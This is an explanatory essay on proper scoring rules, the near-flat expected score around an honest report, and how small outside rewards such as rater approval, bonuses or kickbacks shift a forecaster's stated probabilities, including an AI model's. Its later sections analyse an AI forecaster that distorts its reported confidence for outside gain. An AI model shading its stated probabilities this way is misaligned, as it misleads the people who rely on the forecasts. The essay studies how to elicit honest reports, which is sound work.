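# Why proper scoring rules only weakly penalise small misreports, and what small competing incentives do to an AI forecaster's probabilities

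## What does a proper scoring rule reward?

A scoring rule is a formula that calculates a forecaster's reward from the probability she stated and what later happened. Weather services use such rules to grade rain forecasts, and AI developers use them to train language models. A scoring rule is strictly proper if stating the probability she actually holds gives her a higher expected score than stating any other. Strict propriety doesn't determine how much a misreport lowers her expected score. A small misreport lowers it very little, so a modest reward from another source can move her stated probability away from the one she believes.

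The best-known proper scoring rule came out of a long argument among meteorologists about how to grade their own work. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) complained that existing grading systems tempted forecasters to hedge, because working out which forecast would score well was often easier than predicting the weather. He proposed that forecasters state probabilities and be penalised by the squared distance between the stated probability and the outcome. By 1988, the US National Weather Service was using a slightly modified version of Brier's score, according to *A new measure of forecast skill using the Brier score* (1988).

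Suppose a forecaster thinks that rain tomorrow has a probability of 0.7. That number is her belief, p. The number she announces is her report, r, and nothing yet forces the two to agree. Let y be 1 if it rains and 0 if it stays dry. The Brier reward is then

1 − (r − y)²

so a report of 0.7 earns 0.91 if it rains and 0.51 if it does not. Higher is better here, whereas Brier's own scale ran from 0 for perfect forecasts to 2 for the worst possible ones (halving his figure and subtracting it from 1 gives the reward above). He tried the score on ten actual forecasts, covering a stretch in which it rained on three occasions out of ten. They came out at 0.19 on his scale, or a reward of about 0.9. A forecaster with no ability to tell one occasion from another, who said 0.3 every time, would have come out at 0.42, a reward of 0.79.

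When she makes her report, the forecaster does not know y. What she can work out is her expected score: the reward in each case, weighted by her own belief in that case. For the Brier reward this is

p[1 − (1 − r)²] + (1 − p)[1 − r²] = 1 − p + 2pr − r²

As the report r increases, the expected score changes at the rate 2p − 2r, where p is the forecaster's belief. This rate is positive when r is below p, zero when r equals p, and negative when r is above p. Whatever the forecaster believes, reporting exactly that belief is therefore the only way to maximise the expected score.

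The other rule that matters for AI is the logarithmic score, or log score, which is ln r if the event happens and ln(1 − r) if it does not. Scores are negative, and the best possible score is 0. The same kind of calculation shows that the expected score is also highest at r = p. The log score differs from the Brier reward mostly at the extremes. If the event does not happen, a report of 0.99 scores about −4.6 and a report of 1 scores minus infinity.

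Some sensible-looking formulas lack this property. The teaching notes *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) include an exercise on absolute error, where the penalty is the distance between report and outcome. Under this penalty, a forecaster does best to report 1 whenever her belief is above one half and 0 whenever it is below, so her report leaves out most of what she knows. The table shows the expected scores for a forecaster whose belief is 0.7.

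| Report | Brier reward if it rains | Brier reward if it stays dry | Expected Brier reward | Expected log score | Expected value of 1 − \|r − y\| |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | −0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.79 | −0.61 | 0.58 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.75 | −0.76 | 0.66 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.70 | −∞ | 0.70 |

A scoring rule gives a forecaster who reports probability r a reward of S(r, 1) if the event happens and S(r, 0) if it does not. The rule is strictly proper if, for every belief p, the expected score pS(r, 1) + (1 − p)S(r, 0) is highest only at r = p. If the honest report always has the highest expected score but sometimes ties with others, the rule is proper but not strictly proper. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, give the zero-one score as an example of a rule that allows ties. The score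 is 1 if the outcome the forecaster called more likely occurs, and 0 otherwise. With a belief of 0.7, reports of 0.51, 0.7 and 0.99 all have an expected score of 0.7, so the rule gives the forecaster no reason to choose one over another.

### The curve behind every proper rule

All proper scoring rules share one geometric structure, and most of what follows about misreporting comes from it. Take a forecaster who is always honest, and ask what score she expects at each belief she might hold. Call the answer G(p), the honest-score function. For the Brier reward, putting r = p in the formula above gives

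G(p) = 1 − p + p²

which is 1 at either end, where she is certain, and dips to 0.75 at p = 0.5, where she knows least. For the log score it is p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is 0 at the ends and about −0.69 in the middle. Both curves sag like a hanging chain. In mathematical terms they are convex: a straight line joining any two points on the curve never passes below it.

Now hold the report fixed and let the belief vary. A report of 0.9 earns 0.99 in rain and 0.19 in dry weather under the Brier reward, whoever makes it. Its expected score therefore climbs in a straight line from 0.19, for someone sure of dry weather, to 0.99, for someone sure of rain. At a belief of 0.9 the line passes through 0.91, which is exactly G(0.9), because there the report is honest. At every other belief it runs below the curve. A line that meets a smooth curve at one point and otherwise stays beneath it is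 the tangent at that point. So the expected score from reporting r while believing p is

G(r) + G′(r)(p − r)

where G′(r) is the slope of the curve at r. For the Brier reward the slope at 0.9 is 0.8, and a forecaster who believes 0.7 but reports 0.9 expects 0.91 − 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.75, the figure in the table. Had she been honest, she would have been on the curve itself, at 0.79.

In a graph of the formula, the forecaster's belief is a point on the horizontal axis, and her report selects a line tangent to the curve. She wants the tangent that is highest at that point. A tangent to a convex curve never rises above the curve, so she does best with the one that touches the curve at her belief, which she selects by reporting honestly. If the curve is strictly convex, meaning it has no straight stretches, every other tangent is lower at that point, and the rule is strictly proper.

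Conversely, any smooth, strictly convex curve G over the beliefs from 0 to 1 defines a strictly proper scoring rule. The tangent to the curve at a report r gives the rewards for that report. Its height at p = 1, G(r) + (1 − r)G′(r), is the reward if the event happens, and its height at p = 0, G(r) − rG′(r), is the reward if it does not. Strictly proper rules therefore correspond one-to-one with these curves.

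*Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) traces this correspondence to a 1956 paper by the computer scientist John McCarthy, who dealt with events that have finitely many outcomes, and credits Gneiting and Raftery with the complete version in 2007. The statistician Leonard Savage developed the idea in 1971 as part of a theory of subjective probability, and the formula often carries his name. In a letter summarising his 1956 paper, McCarthy (1981) recalled that a colleague had found an error affecting the case of two possible outcomes, and admitted that he had lost interest and never understood exactly what the problem was. The correspondence does hold in that case, and Gneiting and Raftery state it rigorously, allowing for curves with kinks, where several lines can touch the curve at the same point.

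A proper scoring rule rewards a forecaster for knowing more as well as for reporting her beliefs honestly. McCarthy wanted to pay a weatherman in a way that encouraged both honest reports and the experiments that the client would have chosen to run, given their cost. Suppose a forecaster starts at 0.5, where her expected Brier score is 0.75 if she reports honestly, and a look at the radar would move her belief to either 0.2 or 0.8 with equal chance. At both of those beliefs the expected score is 0.84, so she expects looking to raise her score by 0.09. More generally, because G is convex, gathering information never lowers the score that an honest forecaster expects beforehand.

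The strength of this reward at a given belief depends on how sharply the curve bends there. The second derivative, G″(p), measures this bending as the rate at which the curve's slope changes with the belief, and is called curvature below. The Brier reward has a curvature of 2 everywhere. The log score has a curvature of 1/(p(1 − p)), which is 4 at a belief of 0.5, about 11 at 0.1 and about 101 at 0.01. The zero-one score's curve is two straight lines that meet in a kink at 0.5, so its curvature is zero at every other belief, which is why reports of 0.51 and 0.99 earn the same score. Curvature determines how fast the expected loss from a misreport grows with the size of the misreport.

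The curvature also has a practical meaning. People who use a forecast to make a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to take an umbrella, each have a threshold, the probability of rain above which carrying the umbrella is worth the bother. These thresholds differ from person to person. Gneiting and Raftery, building on work by the statistician Mark Schervish, show that a proper rule for a yes-or-no event amounts to a weighting of such thresholds, where the weight at each threshold is the curvature there. The Brier reward weights all thresholds equally. The log score puts far more weight on people who would act on a one per cent chance, or who would act only if the chance were at least ninety-nine per cent, so it is better suited to rare disasters than to everyday decisions.

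### What the result assumes

The argument for honesty rests on two assumptions. One is that the forecaster maximises the expected value of this score and cares about nothing else that her report could affect. If a television forecaster gets angry letters after unexpected rain but not after unexpected sunshine, she has a reason, not included in the formula, to overstate the chance of rain.

The way an employer combines scores can also give a forecaster a reason to misreport. Meteorologists often convert raw scores into skill scores, which measure a forecaster's improvement over a reference, such as the historical average for the date, as a fraction of the largest possible improvement. Gneiting and Raftery point out that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying rule is proper. In 1973, the meteorologist Allan Murphy studied how forecasters could hedge under skill scores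 based on the Brier score, and found that the gain from hedging becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows. Hedging is therefore less of a concern for a weather service with thousands of forecasts than for a contest with twenty questions.

The other assumption is that the report has no effect on the event. The tangent argument held the forecaster's belief fixed while she chose among lines. If announcing a higher number changed the probability of rain, her belief would change with her choice, and the line that touches the curve at her old belief may no longer be the best one. McCarthy explicitly assumed in 1956 that neither the forecaster nor the client can influence the predicted event. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) quote him in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* and observe that most later work has kept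 the assumption. It is safe for rain but poor for traffic, where a forecast of congestion sends drivers onto other roads.

### Training signal or payoff

A scoring rule can "reward" an AI system in two ways. In training, a developer's procedure scores each of the system's outputs and adjusts its internal parameters so that higher-scoring outputs become more likely. The finished model may not represent the score at all, let alone aim at it. Alternatively, a system may treat the score as a payoff, calculating the expected score of each possible report and giving the report with the highest. The forecaster in the preceding paragraphs was of this second kind.

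In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) mostly study the second kind of forecaster, an expert, human or machine, who reports whatever maximises the expected score. They assume that this forecaster has explicit beliefs, without which it would make little sense to ask whether its reports are honest. They add that their mathematics can also describe training if the forecaster's beliefs are replaced by the distribution from which the training outcomes come. For a model shaped by training, however, a competing incentive has to be something the training procedure also rewarded, such as the approval of human raters, whereas for a system that pursues payoffs it can be anything the system values and can influence through its report.

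Language models are, in a sense, trained with a proper scoring rule from the start. As Oesterheld and colleagues note, the loss that developers minimise when they train a model to predict text is the log score with its sign reversed. But this loss scores the probabilities the model assigns to the next word. When a model writes that it is ninety per cent sure of an answer, that statement is itself text, and learning to predict text does not by itself make the stated confidence match how often the model is right. Further training on questions with checkable answers may not help. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, as with the zero-one score, a guess never scores lower than an admission of doubt, and overconfidence is not penalised. Developers who want a usable probability can have the model state one beside its answer and reward it by the Brier or log score, so that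 confidence in a wrong answer lowers the reward.

The reported probability helps people decide whether to check an answer or act on a forecast. It matters more in proposals for what AI safety researchers call an oracle AI, a system that makes predictions about the world and does not pursue goals of its own. Oesterheld and colleagues consider proper scoring rules as a possible objective for such systems. One difficulty they point out is that a forecast can affect the event it predicts. For example, if an AI predicts stock prices, people may buy or sell because of its predictions, which can change the prices.

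## What does a small misreport cost in expected score?

A forecaster who believes rain has a probability of 0.7 but reports 0.75 lowers her expected Brier reward from 0.79 to 0.7875, a loss of 0.0025. If she reports 0.9 instead, she loses 0.04. The misreport is then four times as large, and the loss is sixteen times as large.

The score loss is the expected score that a forecaster gives up by reporting r when her belief is p. On the graph of the honest-score function G, it is the vertical gap at p between the curve and the line that touches the curve at r:

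G(p) − G(r) − G′(r)(p − r)

For the Brier reward, subtracting the expected score 1 − p + 2pr − r² from the honest score 1 − p + p² leaves p² − 2pr + r², so the score loss is exactly (r − p)². It depends only on the distance between report and belief. Under the log score, the same subtraction gives

p ln(p/r) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − r))

which statisticians call the Kullback–Leibler divergence and measure in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Reporting 0.75 with a belief of 0.7 costs about 0.0064 nats. The table gives the loss for misreports of four sizes, worked out from the two formulas.

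| Misreport | Brier, any belief | Log, belief 0.5 | Log, belief 0.7, report too high | Log, belief 0.7, report too low | Log, belief 0.99, report too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 | 0.0031 |
| 5 points | 0.0025 | 0.0050 | 0.0064 | 0.0056 | 0.0334 |
| 10 points | 0.0100 | 0.0204 | 0.0282 | 0.0216 | 0.0814 |
| 20 points | 0.0400 | 0.0872 | 0.1537 | 0.0823 | 0.1930 |

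The last column covers only reports that are too low, because a forecaster whose true belief is 0.99 and who reports one percentage point higher is reporting 1, which has an expected log score of minus infinity.

Both rules follow a pattern that holds for any smooth curve G. The curve and the tangent line meet at r. Moving from r towards p, the line keeps the slope G′(r) while the slope of the curve changes, and the gap between them at p is the accumulated difference in slope:

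score loss = ∫ from p to r of [G′(r) − G′(t)] dt

If the curvature G″ is roughly constant between p and r, the difference in slope grows steadily from zero at r to about G″(p)|r − p| at p. The integral is then the area of a triangle with base |r − p| and that height, so

score loss ≈ ½G″(p)(r − p)²

This formula is exact for the Brier reward, whose curvature is 2 everywhere. For the log score at a belief of 0.7, it gives an expected loss of 0.0060 for reporting 0.75, close to the true 0.0064. It is much less accurate near certainty. At a belief of 0.99, it gives a loss of 0.0051 for reporting 0.98, compared with the true 0.0031, because the curvature halves between those two points. In the lecture slides *ExpEcon Methods*, the economist P. J. Healy uses G″ in the same way, calling it the "local incentive not to deviate" from the honest report.

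### Why every proper rule is flat near the honest report

No proper scoring rule can penalise small misreports in proportion to their size at any belief strictly between 0 and 1.

Suppose the report is above the belief. The slope of a convex curve never falls from left to right, so at every point t between p and r the difference G′(r) − G′(t) is at most G′(r) − G′(p). Putting this maximum into the integral gives

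score loss ≤ |r − p| × |G′(r) − G′(p)|

and the same argument works for a report below the belief. Now divide both sides by |r − p|. The loss per unit of misreport is at most the change in slope between belief and report, and that change shrinks to zero as the report approaches the belief. The score loss therefore shrinks faster than the misreport, which is what flatness means.

Even if the curve has a kink at p, where the slope jumps, the expected loss still shrinks faster than the misreport as r approaches p. If r approaches from above, all the points between them lie on the upper side of the kink, so the slope to use at p is the one just above it, and G′(r) converges to that slope. The same argument works from below, using the slope just under the kink. For example, adding |p − 0.5| to the Brier curve puts a kink at 0.5. A forecaster with a belief of exactly 0.5 still loses only 0.0001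 by reporting 0.51. If her belief were 0.49, reporting 0.51 would take her across the kink and lose her 0.0204, about fifty times the ordinary Brier loss. Reporting 0.499 would lose her only 0.00008, because it stays on the same side of the kink as her belief.

The same obstacle appears when we add the loss from believing p and reporting r to the loss from believing r and reporting p. The sum is exactly |r − p| × |G′(r) − G′(p)|. If each loss were at least c per unit of distance, for some fixed c > 0, the slope of G would have to rise by at least 2c between any two beliefs, however close together. If we divide the interval from 0.4 to 0.6 into n steps, the slope would have to rise by at least 2cn in total, which is impossible for a curve with finite slopes because n can be as large as we like.

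Beliefs of exactly 0 or 1 can be exceptions, because the curve's slope may be infinite there. Under the log score, a forecaster who is certain of rain loses about 0.010 nats by reporting 0.99 and 0.020 by reporting 0.98, so her loss is nearly proportional to the misreport. The Brier curve has finite slopes at its ends, and the loss stays quadratic even there.

### How long a record reveals a small misreport?

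A forecaster can calculate her expected loss because she knows her own belief, but anyone checking her work has only her reports and the outcomes. An exercise in *Proper Scoring Rules* is to explain why a forecaster with the right probability will outscore one with the wrong probability "in the long run", which for small errors means over a very large number of forecasts.

Suppose a forecaster faces a series of independent events that each have a probability of 0.5. She knows this, but always reports 0.55. The direct check is whether events given a probability of 0.55 happen 55 per cent of the time, as calibration requires. These will happen about 50 per cent of the time, a gap of 0.05. The observed frequency over n events has a standard error of 0.5/√n, so the gap reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance, 1.96 standard errors, when n is about 384.

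Detecting the bias by comparing Brier scores takes four times as many forecasts as the calibration check. An honest forecaster reports 0.5 and scores 0.75 whether or not the event occurs. The biased forecaster reports 0.55 and scores 0.7975 if the event occurs and 0.6975 if it does not. She averages 0.0025 less per forecast than the honest forecaster, but each of her scores is 0.05 above or below her own average. Her deficit therefore reaches 1.96 standard errors only after about 1,537 forecasts. With a bias of one percentage point, the calibration check needs about 9,600 forecasts and the score comparison about 38,400.

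With these numbers of forecasts, the expected gap only just reaches the threshold, so a checker would miss the bias about half the time by chance. To have an 80 per cent chance of catching a five-point bias, a checker needs about 785 forecasts with the calibration test and about 3,140 with the score comparison.

Multiplying every score by a hundred doesn't make the misreport easier to detect. The average deficit and the random variation around it both grow a hundredfold, and the calibration check doesn't use scores. Switching to the log score barely helps either. At a belief of 0.5, it roughly doubles both the average penalty for the misreport and the noise, so the comparison still takes about 1,532 forecasts.

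The example also assumes that the bias always points the same way and that all the events are equally likely. If the forecaster shades some reports up and others down, comparing her average report with the overall frequency can miss both biases. A failed calibration check also does not show that she misreported, because someone who sincerely believed 0.55 would leave the same record.

### Feeble instructions

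From the mid-1950s, experimental psychologists studying perception paid subjects for correct responses, on the theory that a subject who wants money will report what she saw or heard. Winterfeldt and Edwards (1973), in *Costs and Payoffs in Perceptual Research*, called this "validation by cupidity" and thought it the best method available. They also argued that it was weak, because the payoffs determine a subject's best response but hardly penalise her for choosing another. Decision analysts had discovered the same thing "with dismay, perhaps a dozen times", and called it the problem of flat maxima.

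Winterfeldt and Edwards described the flatness of scoring rules as already well known, citing Murphy and Winkler's *Scoring rules in probability assessment and evaluation* (1970). Their diagram for the quadratic rule (the same rule as the Brier reward) shows the loss as the gap between two tangents. They added that the more uncertain a subject is, the less she loses from a poor report. That is true of the log score, but under the quadratic rule a five-point misreport lowers the expected score by 0.0025 whatever she believes.

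Their paper's new contribution was the range of tasks it covered. In one example, a subject says which of two objects is brighter, earning a cent if she is right and nothing if she is wrong. Her best strategy is to use a cutoff of 0.5, naming the first object whenever she thinks the probability that it is brighter is above that. If all levels of confidence are equally common, a cutoff anywhere between 0.25 and 0.75 costs her at most about 8 per cent of the best possible earnings. Choosing a new cutoff at random on every trial costs less than 12 per cent.

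These small losses can accompany a large error in what the experimenter is trying to measure. In experiments on detecting faint signals, researchers estimate a subject's sensitivity from her answers. Winterfeldt and Edwards calculated that a subject whose cutoff for reporting a signal varies from trial to trial could appear to have a sensitivity of 1.4 when the true value was 2.0, and lose less than a tenth of her expected earnings. Similarly, the score a forecaster loses by misreporting a probability is a poor guide to how much the error harms someone who relies on it.

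They were "very pessimistic" about using scoring rules to improve probability estimates, though they said no experiment had yet tested the effect of changing the payoffs. They allowed that a rule might still help explain to subjects what a probability estimate means. In the same year, the psychologists Jensen and Peterson published an experiment that varied the payoffs. According to Bickel's *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules* (2007), Jensen and Peterson found that the choice among three standard rules made little difference, while steeper payoffs led subjects to state lower probabilities for the answer they thought most likely.

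### Comparing three rules on one scale

The third standard rule is the spherical score, which divides the probability given to the outcome that occurred by √(r² + (1 − r)²). Comparing losses across rules requires a common scale, since anyone can make a loss look bigger by multiplying the rule. Bickel sets each rule so that full confidence in the right answer earns 1 and a report of 0.5 earns 0. Applying the loss formula on that scale gives these costs for a five-point exaggeration:

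| Belief and report | Log | Quadratic | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief 0.5, report 0.55 | 0.0072 | 0.0100 | 0.0120 |
| Belief 0.9, report 0.95 | 0.0298 | 0.0100 | 0.0052 |

The order reverses between the two rows. The log score penalises a misreport least in the middle of the range and most near the ends. Bickel also notes, following Savage, that for two outcomes only the quadratic rule has a symmetric loss. Under that rule, believing 0.7 and reporting 0.9 loses as much expected score as believing 0.9 and reporting 0.7. The first misreport loses 0.154 nats under the unscaled log score, and the second loses 0.116.

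Bickel mainly studies forecasters who dislike risk. If such a forecaster is paid according to her score, she does best to move her report towards 0.5, where the two possible payments are closer together. How far she moves depends on the stakes relative to her risk tolerance, a sum of money that measures how large a gamble she will accept. When the reward for a fully confident right answer is a tenth of that sum, the largest shift under any of the three rules is less than 0.04. When the reward equals that sum, the largest shift is about 0.20.

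Under the quadratic rule with the smaller stakes, Bickel's condition gives a best report of about 0.764 for a forecaster whose belief is 0.8. This cautious report lowers her expected score by only 0.005, on a scale where a fully confident right answer earns 1, because the expected score is nearly flat around the honest report.

The log score usually produces the smallest shifts, even though it has the lowest curvature in the middle of the range. Bickel attributes this to the gap between the score for being right and the score for being wrong. For reports between 0.5 and about 0.88, that gap is narrower under the log score than under the other two rules, so the forecaster faces less of a gamble.

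Bickel finds these results reassuring. If people cannot judge their own beliefs more finely than about 0.03, a smaller shift hardly matters, and the payments in ordinary assessment tasks are small enough to keep the shift below that level. But this conclusion depends on the forecaster's attitude to risk. Bickel mentions an earlier calculation by Murphy and Winkler, with a different model of risk aversion, in which a forecaster with a belief of 0.9 would do best to report about 0.64.

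### Why a flat optimum can be good news

Because the expected score is nearly flat around its optimum, an honest forecaster whose belief is off by a few points loses almost nothing, and in many settings the people who use her forecast lose almost nothing either. Suppose the right probability of rain is 0.70 and she announces 0.75. The only people who change their plans are those whose threshold for carrying an umbrella lies between the two numbers. Their decision was nearly a toss-up, so the wrong choice does them little harm. The number of people misled and the average harm to each are both roughly proportional to the error, so the total harm, which the score loss measures, is roughly proportional to the error squared. A user with a great deal at stake and a threshold inside that narrow band can still lose a lot, even when the average loss across users is small.

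Winterfeldt and Edwards suggested more broadly that the world keeps functioning despite so much bad decision-making because large mistakes often lead to small losses. *The Flat Maximum Effect and Linear Scoring Models for Prediction* (1986) disputes that flat maxima are a "curse of insensitivity" for people who build prediction models. If several models perform about equally well, a user can pick the one that is cheapest to build and easiest to understand. This argument is about choosing a model rather than reporting honestly, but in both cases performance changes little near the maximum.

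A forecaster has little reason to remove an error that barely lowers her expected score. Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg (2020), in *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision*, study an expert who must predict tomorrow's toss of a biased coin and can pay to flip it as often as she likes today. Proper rules differ in how much they reward her for making her estimate more precise. Neyman and colleagues define an index that measures the expected error in her estimate under each rule when she chooses the number of flips that maximises her payoff.

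Under the Brier reward, a forecaster who estimates a nearly fair coin's chance of heads from n flips loses about 0.25/n of expected score, which is the expected squared error of her estimate. One more flip therefore improves her expected score by about 0.25/n². If each flip carries a deduction of 0.0001, she does best to stop after about 50 flips, with a typical error of seven percentage points. Halving that error takes four times as many flips, which is worthwhile only if the deduction per flip is no more than a sixteenth as large.

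## How far does a small reward from outside the score move the report?

Suppose a weather forecaster earns the Brier reward and also has a contract with an umbrella seller, who pays her 0.1 times whatever chance of rain she announces. She believes the chance is 0.7. If she announces 0.71 instead, the seller pays her 0.001 more and her expected Brier reward falls by 0.0001, so she gains ten times what she loses. Each further increase of 0.01 adds the same amount to the seller's payment but reduces her expected Brier reward by more than the last. Her best report is 0.75, where the marginal gain from the seller equals the marginal loss in expected Brier reward.

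Any outside incentive that depends on the report can be written as e·h(r). The function h describes how the reward varies with the report, and e is its size, in the same units as the score. For the umbrella contract, h(r) = r and e = 0.1. For a language model in training, h might be the extra approval that human raters give to confident answers. The forecaster's expected total reward is

G(r) + G′(r)(p − r) + e·h(r)

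As r increases, the first two terms together change at the rate G″(r)(p − r), because the slope G′(r) appears twice with opposite signs and cancels. The outside reward changes at the rate e·h′(r). At the best report the two rates sum to zero, which gives

r − p = e·h′(r)/G″(r)

The left side is the distortion, the gap between the best report and the belief. It grows in proportion to e and also grows with h′(r), the amount by which the outside reward rises per unit of report. Because only this slope of the reward matters, a fixed retainer from the umbrella seller would not move the forecast, however large it was. A resort owner who paid the forecaster for announcing sunshine would make the slope negative and pull the report down. A higher curvature G″(r) reduces the distortion because it makes every misreport lose more expected score.

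The formula holds when h is smooth and the best report lies strictly between 0 and 1. Under the umbrella contract, a forecaster who believes the probability is 0.97 reports 1.

Wüthrich, York and Parkes, in *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives*, explain the effect by comparing slopes. The expected score is flat at the true belief but the outside incentive is not, so the outside incentive is always steeper within some small zone around the belief. A forecaster who maximises her total reward will move her report at least to the edge of that zone.

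### Large distortions from small gains

Under the Brier reward with h(r) = r, the distortion is e/2. The forecaster gains e²/2 from the outside reward and loses e²/4 in expected score, for a net gain of e²/4.

| Size of outside reward, e | Distortion | Outside gain | Score loss | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.0002 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.00005 | 0.000025 | 0.000025 |

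Dividing e by ten divides the distortion by ten but divides the score loss and the net gain by a hundred, because the distortion is first-order in e and the other two are second-order. The same holds for any smooth rule with positive curvature, where the score loss and the net gain are each about ½(e·h′)²/G″.

The net gain is also so small that people may not bother to misreport. With e = 0.1, a forecaster who dislikes lying enough to give up 0.0025 of reward will stay honest, and someone who cannot work out her best report to within a few points has little reason to try harder. But a training procedure that adjusts a model in whichever direction raises its average reward responds to how fast the reward rises as the report changes. At the honest report, the total reward rises at the rate e as the report increases, even though the eventual gain is only e²/4.

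### Rare events

The same outside reward distorts a forecast more under some scoring rules than others, and the rules differ most for very unlikely or very likely events. The table gives the best reports when h(r) = r and e = 0.02.

| Belief | Report under Brier | Report under log score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.0102 |
| 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.1018 |
| 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.5050 |
| 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.9902 |

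The Brier reward has the same curvature everywhere, so every report moves by one percentage point. That shift doubles the stated risk of an event with a probability of 0.01, and it turns a belief of 0.99 into a claim of certainty.

Under the log score, the reward shifts the log-odds of the report by about e, whatever the forecaster believes. A report of r corresponds to odds of r/(1 − r), so a probability of 0.01 means odds of 1 to 99, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A small change in the report changes its log-odds by that amount divided by r(1 − r). Since the curvature of the log score is 1/(r(1 − r)), the r(1 − r) terms cancel when the distortion formula is converted to log-odds, leaving about e. With e = 0.02, the forecaster multiplies the odds she states by about 1.02, whether the event is a coin toss or a one-in-a-hundred accident.

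This advantage depends on how the outside reward varies with the report. The umbrella seller pays by the percentage point, but a newspaper editor may give as much prominence to a risk that rises from 1 to 2 per cent as to one that rises from 20 to 40. The editor's reward grows with the logarithm of the report, h(r) = ln r, so its slope is 1/r, which is steep for rare events. With the same e of 0.02, a forecaster who believes 0.01 does best to report about 0.105 under the Brier reward and about 0.029 under the log score, which is closer to the belief but still nearly three times as high.

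### A bonus for crossing a line

Suppose the umbrella seller changes the contract to pay a bonus of 0.01 if the announced chance of rain is 0.7 or more, and nothing otherwise. The distortion formula no longer applies, because the outside reward jumps at 0.7 and is flat everywhere else. The forecaster instead compares her honest report with the nearest report that earns the bonus. If she believes the chance is 0.62, announcing 0.7 lowers her expected Brier reward by 0.0064, so the bonus is worth taking. If she believes it is 0.59, announcing 0.7 lowers her expected reward by 0.0121, so she reports 0.59.

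Under the Brier reward, a misreport of size d lowers the expected score by d², so a bonus B for reaching a threshold makes misreports of up to √B worthwhile. A bonus of 0.01 is enough to move the report by 10 percentage points, and a bonus of 0.0001 is enough to move it by one. For other smooth rules and small bonuses, the limit is about √(2B/G″), where G″ is the second derivative of the expected score for an honest report.

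| Size of reward | Shift if it grows evenly with the report | Largest shift if it is a bonus at a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.10 |
| 0.0001 | 0.00005 | 0.01 |

The largest shift is much bigger under the bonus, but far fewer forecasts move. At e = 0.01, a reward that grows evenly shifts nearly every forecast by half a point, while the bonus shifts only those where the forecaster's belief is between 0.6 and 0.7. If all beliefs between 0 and 1 are equally common, the bonus moves a tenth of the forecasts by 5 points on average, so the average shift over all forecasts is again half a point.

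The choice of rule again matters most for rare events. If the forecaster believes an event has probability 0.01, a bonus of 0.01 can raise her report to as much as 0.11 under the Brier reward, but only to about 0.031 under the log score.

### The mayor's ceremony

Thresholds often arise without anyone offering a bonus, because people use forecasts to choose between actions. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) studies an expert who cares which action the decision maker takes. In one example, a small-town mayor must choose between holding a ceremony in the park and holding it in a private banquet hall. She asks the local forecaster for the chance of rain and books the hall if it is above a threshold. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner and gets some satisfaction, or a small kickback, if the ceremony takes place there.

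The model has two utility functions, one for the mayor and one for the forecaster, and each assigns a value to every combination of decision and weather. The mayor's function determines her threshold, the probability of rain at which the park and the hall are equally good for her. The forecaster's report affects her own utility only through the mayor's decision, so for a fixed belief about the weather, her expected utility changes only when the report crosses the threshold. This gives her the same problem as the umbrella seller's bonus did. If she thinks the chance of rain is just below the threshold, she reports a number just above it.

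A mayor who knew exactly what the forecaster stood to gain could cancel it by adjusting the forecaster's pay. Boutilier also considers a mayor who knows each of the forecaster's utilities only to within an interval of width δ. If she underestimates the value of one decision to the forecaster and overestimates that of another, the remaining incentive to misreport can be as large as 2δ. If she always uses the same point in each interval, such as the lower end, the remaining incentive is at most δ.

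If the honest-score function has a curvature of at least m everywhere, a misreport of size d lowers the expected score by at least ½md². The forecaster will not give up more than she can gain, so her misreport is at most √(4δ/m) in the first case and √(2δ/m) in the second. For the Brier reward, m is 2, so with δ = 0.01 the limits are about 14 and 10 percentage points. The second limit is the earlier √B with the leftover incentive in place of the bonus. To halve either limit, the mayor has to reduce her uncertainty about the forecaster's interests to a quarter of what it was.

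Boutilier also derives a tighter limit, proportional to δ, for rules that penalise every misreport by at least a fixed amount per unit of distance from the honest report. No proper rule does this for every belief, because the expected score is flat around an honest report, although a kink at the mayor's threshold can make the loss steeper there.

Suppose rain at an outdoor ceremony would cost the mayor $10,000 and the hall costs $3,000, so she books the hall if the probability of rain is at least 0.3. If the forecaster can profit from misreports of up to 10 percentage points, her loss is largest when the forecaster believes the probability is 0.2. The park would then have an expected cost of $2,000, but she spends $3,000 on the hall. Her expected loss is never more than $1,000, because the forecaster can change her decision only when the two options have similar expected costs. If all beliefs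 are equally common, her average loss is $50 per ceremony. Boutilier proves more generally that the decision maker's loss is at most proportional to the size of the misreport, and that the proportion depends on how fast the difference in value between the two options changes with the probability.

The mayor could also keep her threshold secret, which in Boutilier's analysis weakens the incentive to misreport without removing it. Suppose the kickback is worth 0.01 and the forecaster thinks the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.1 and 0.5. Each extra point on her report in that range then raises her chance of getting the kickback by 2.5 percentage points. Her expected kickback now rises steadily with her report, at a slope of 0.025, instead of jumping at a known threshold. The distortion formula gives a shift of 1.25 points. Secrecy therefore replaces a possible misreport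 of 10 points near the threshold with a small one across the whole range.

### Can small incentives be ignored?

One could argue that this matters little, because the forecaster gains almost nothing by misreporting, her score barely changes, and the mayor loses only $50. When many people with different thresholds use the same forecast, the total harm to them is also roughly proportional to the square of the distortion, so a small outside incentive should do very little damage.

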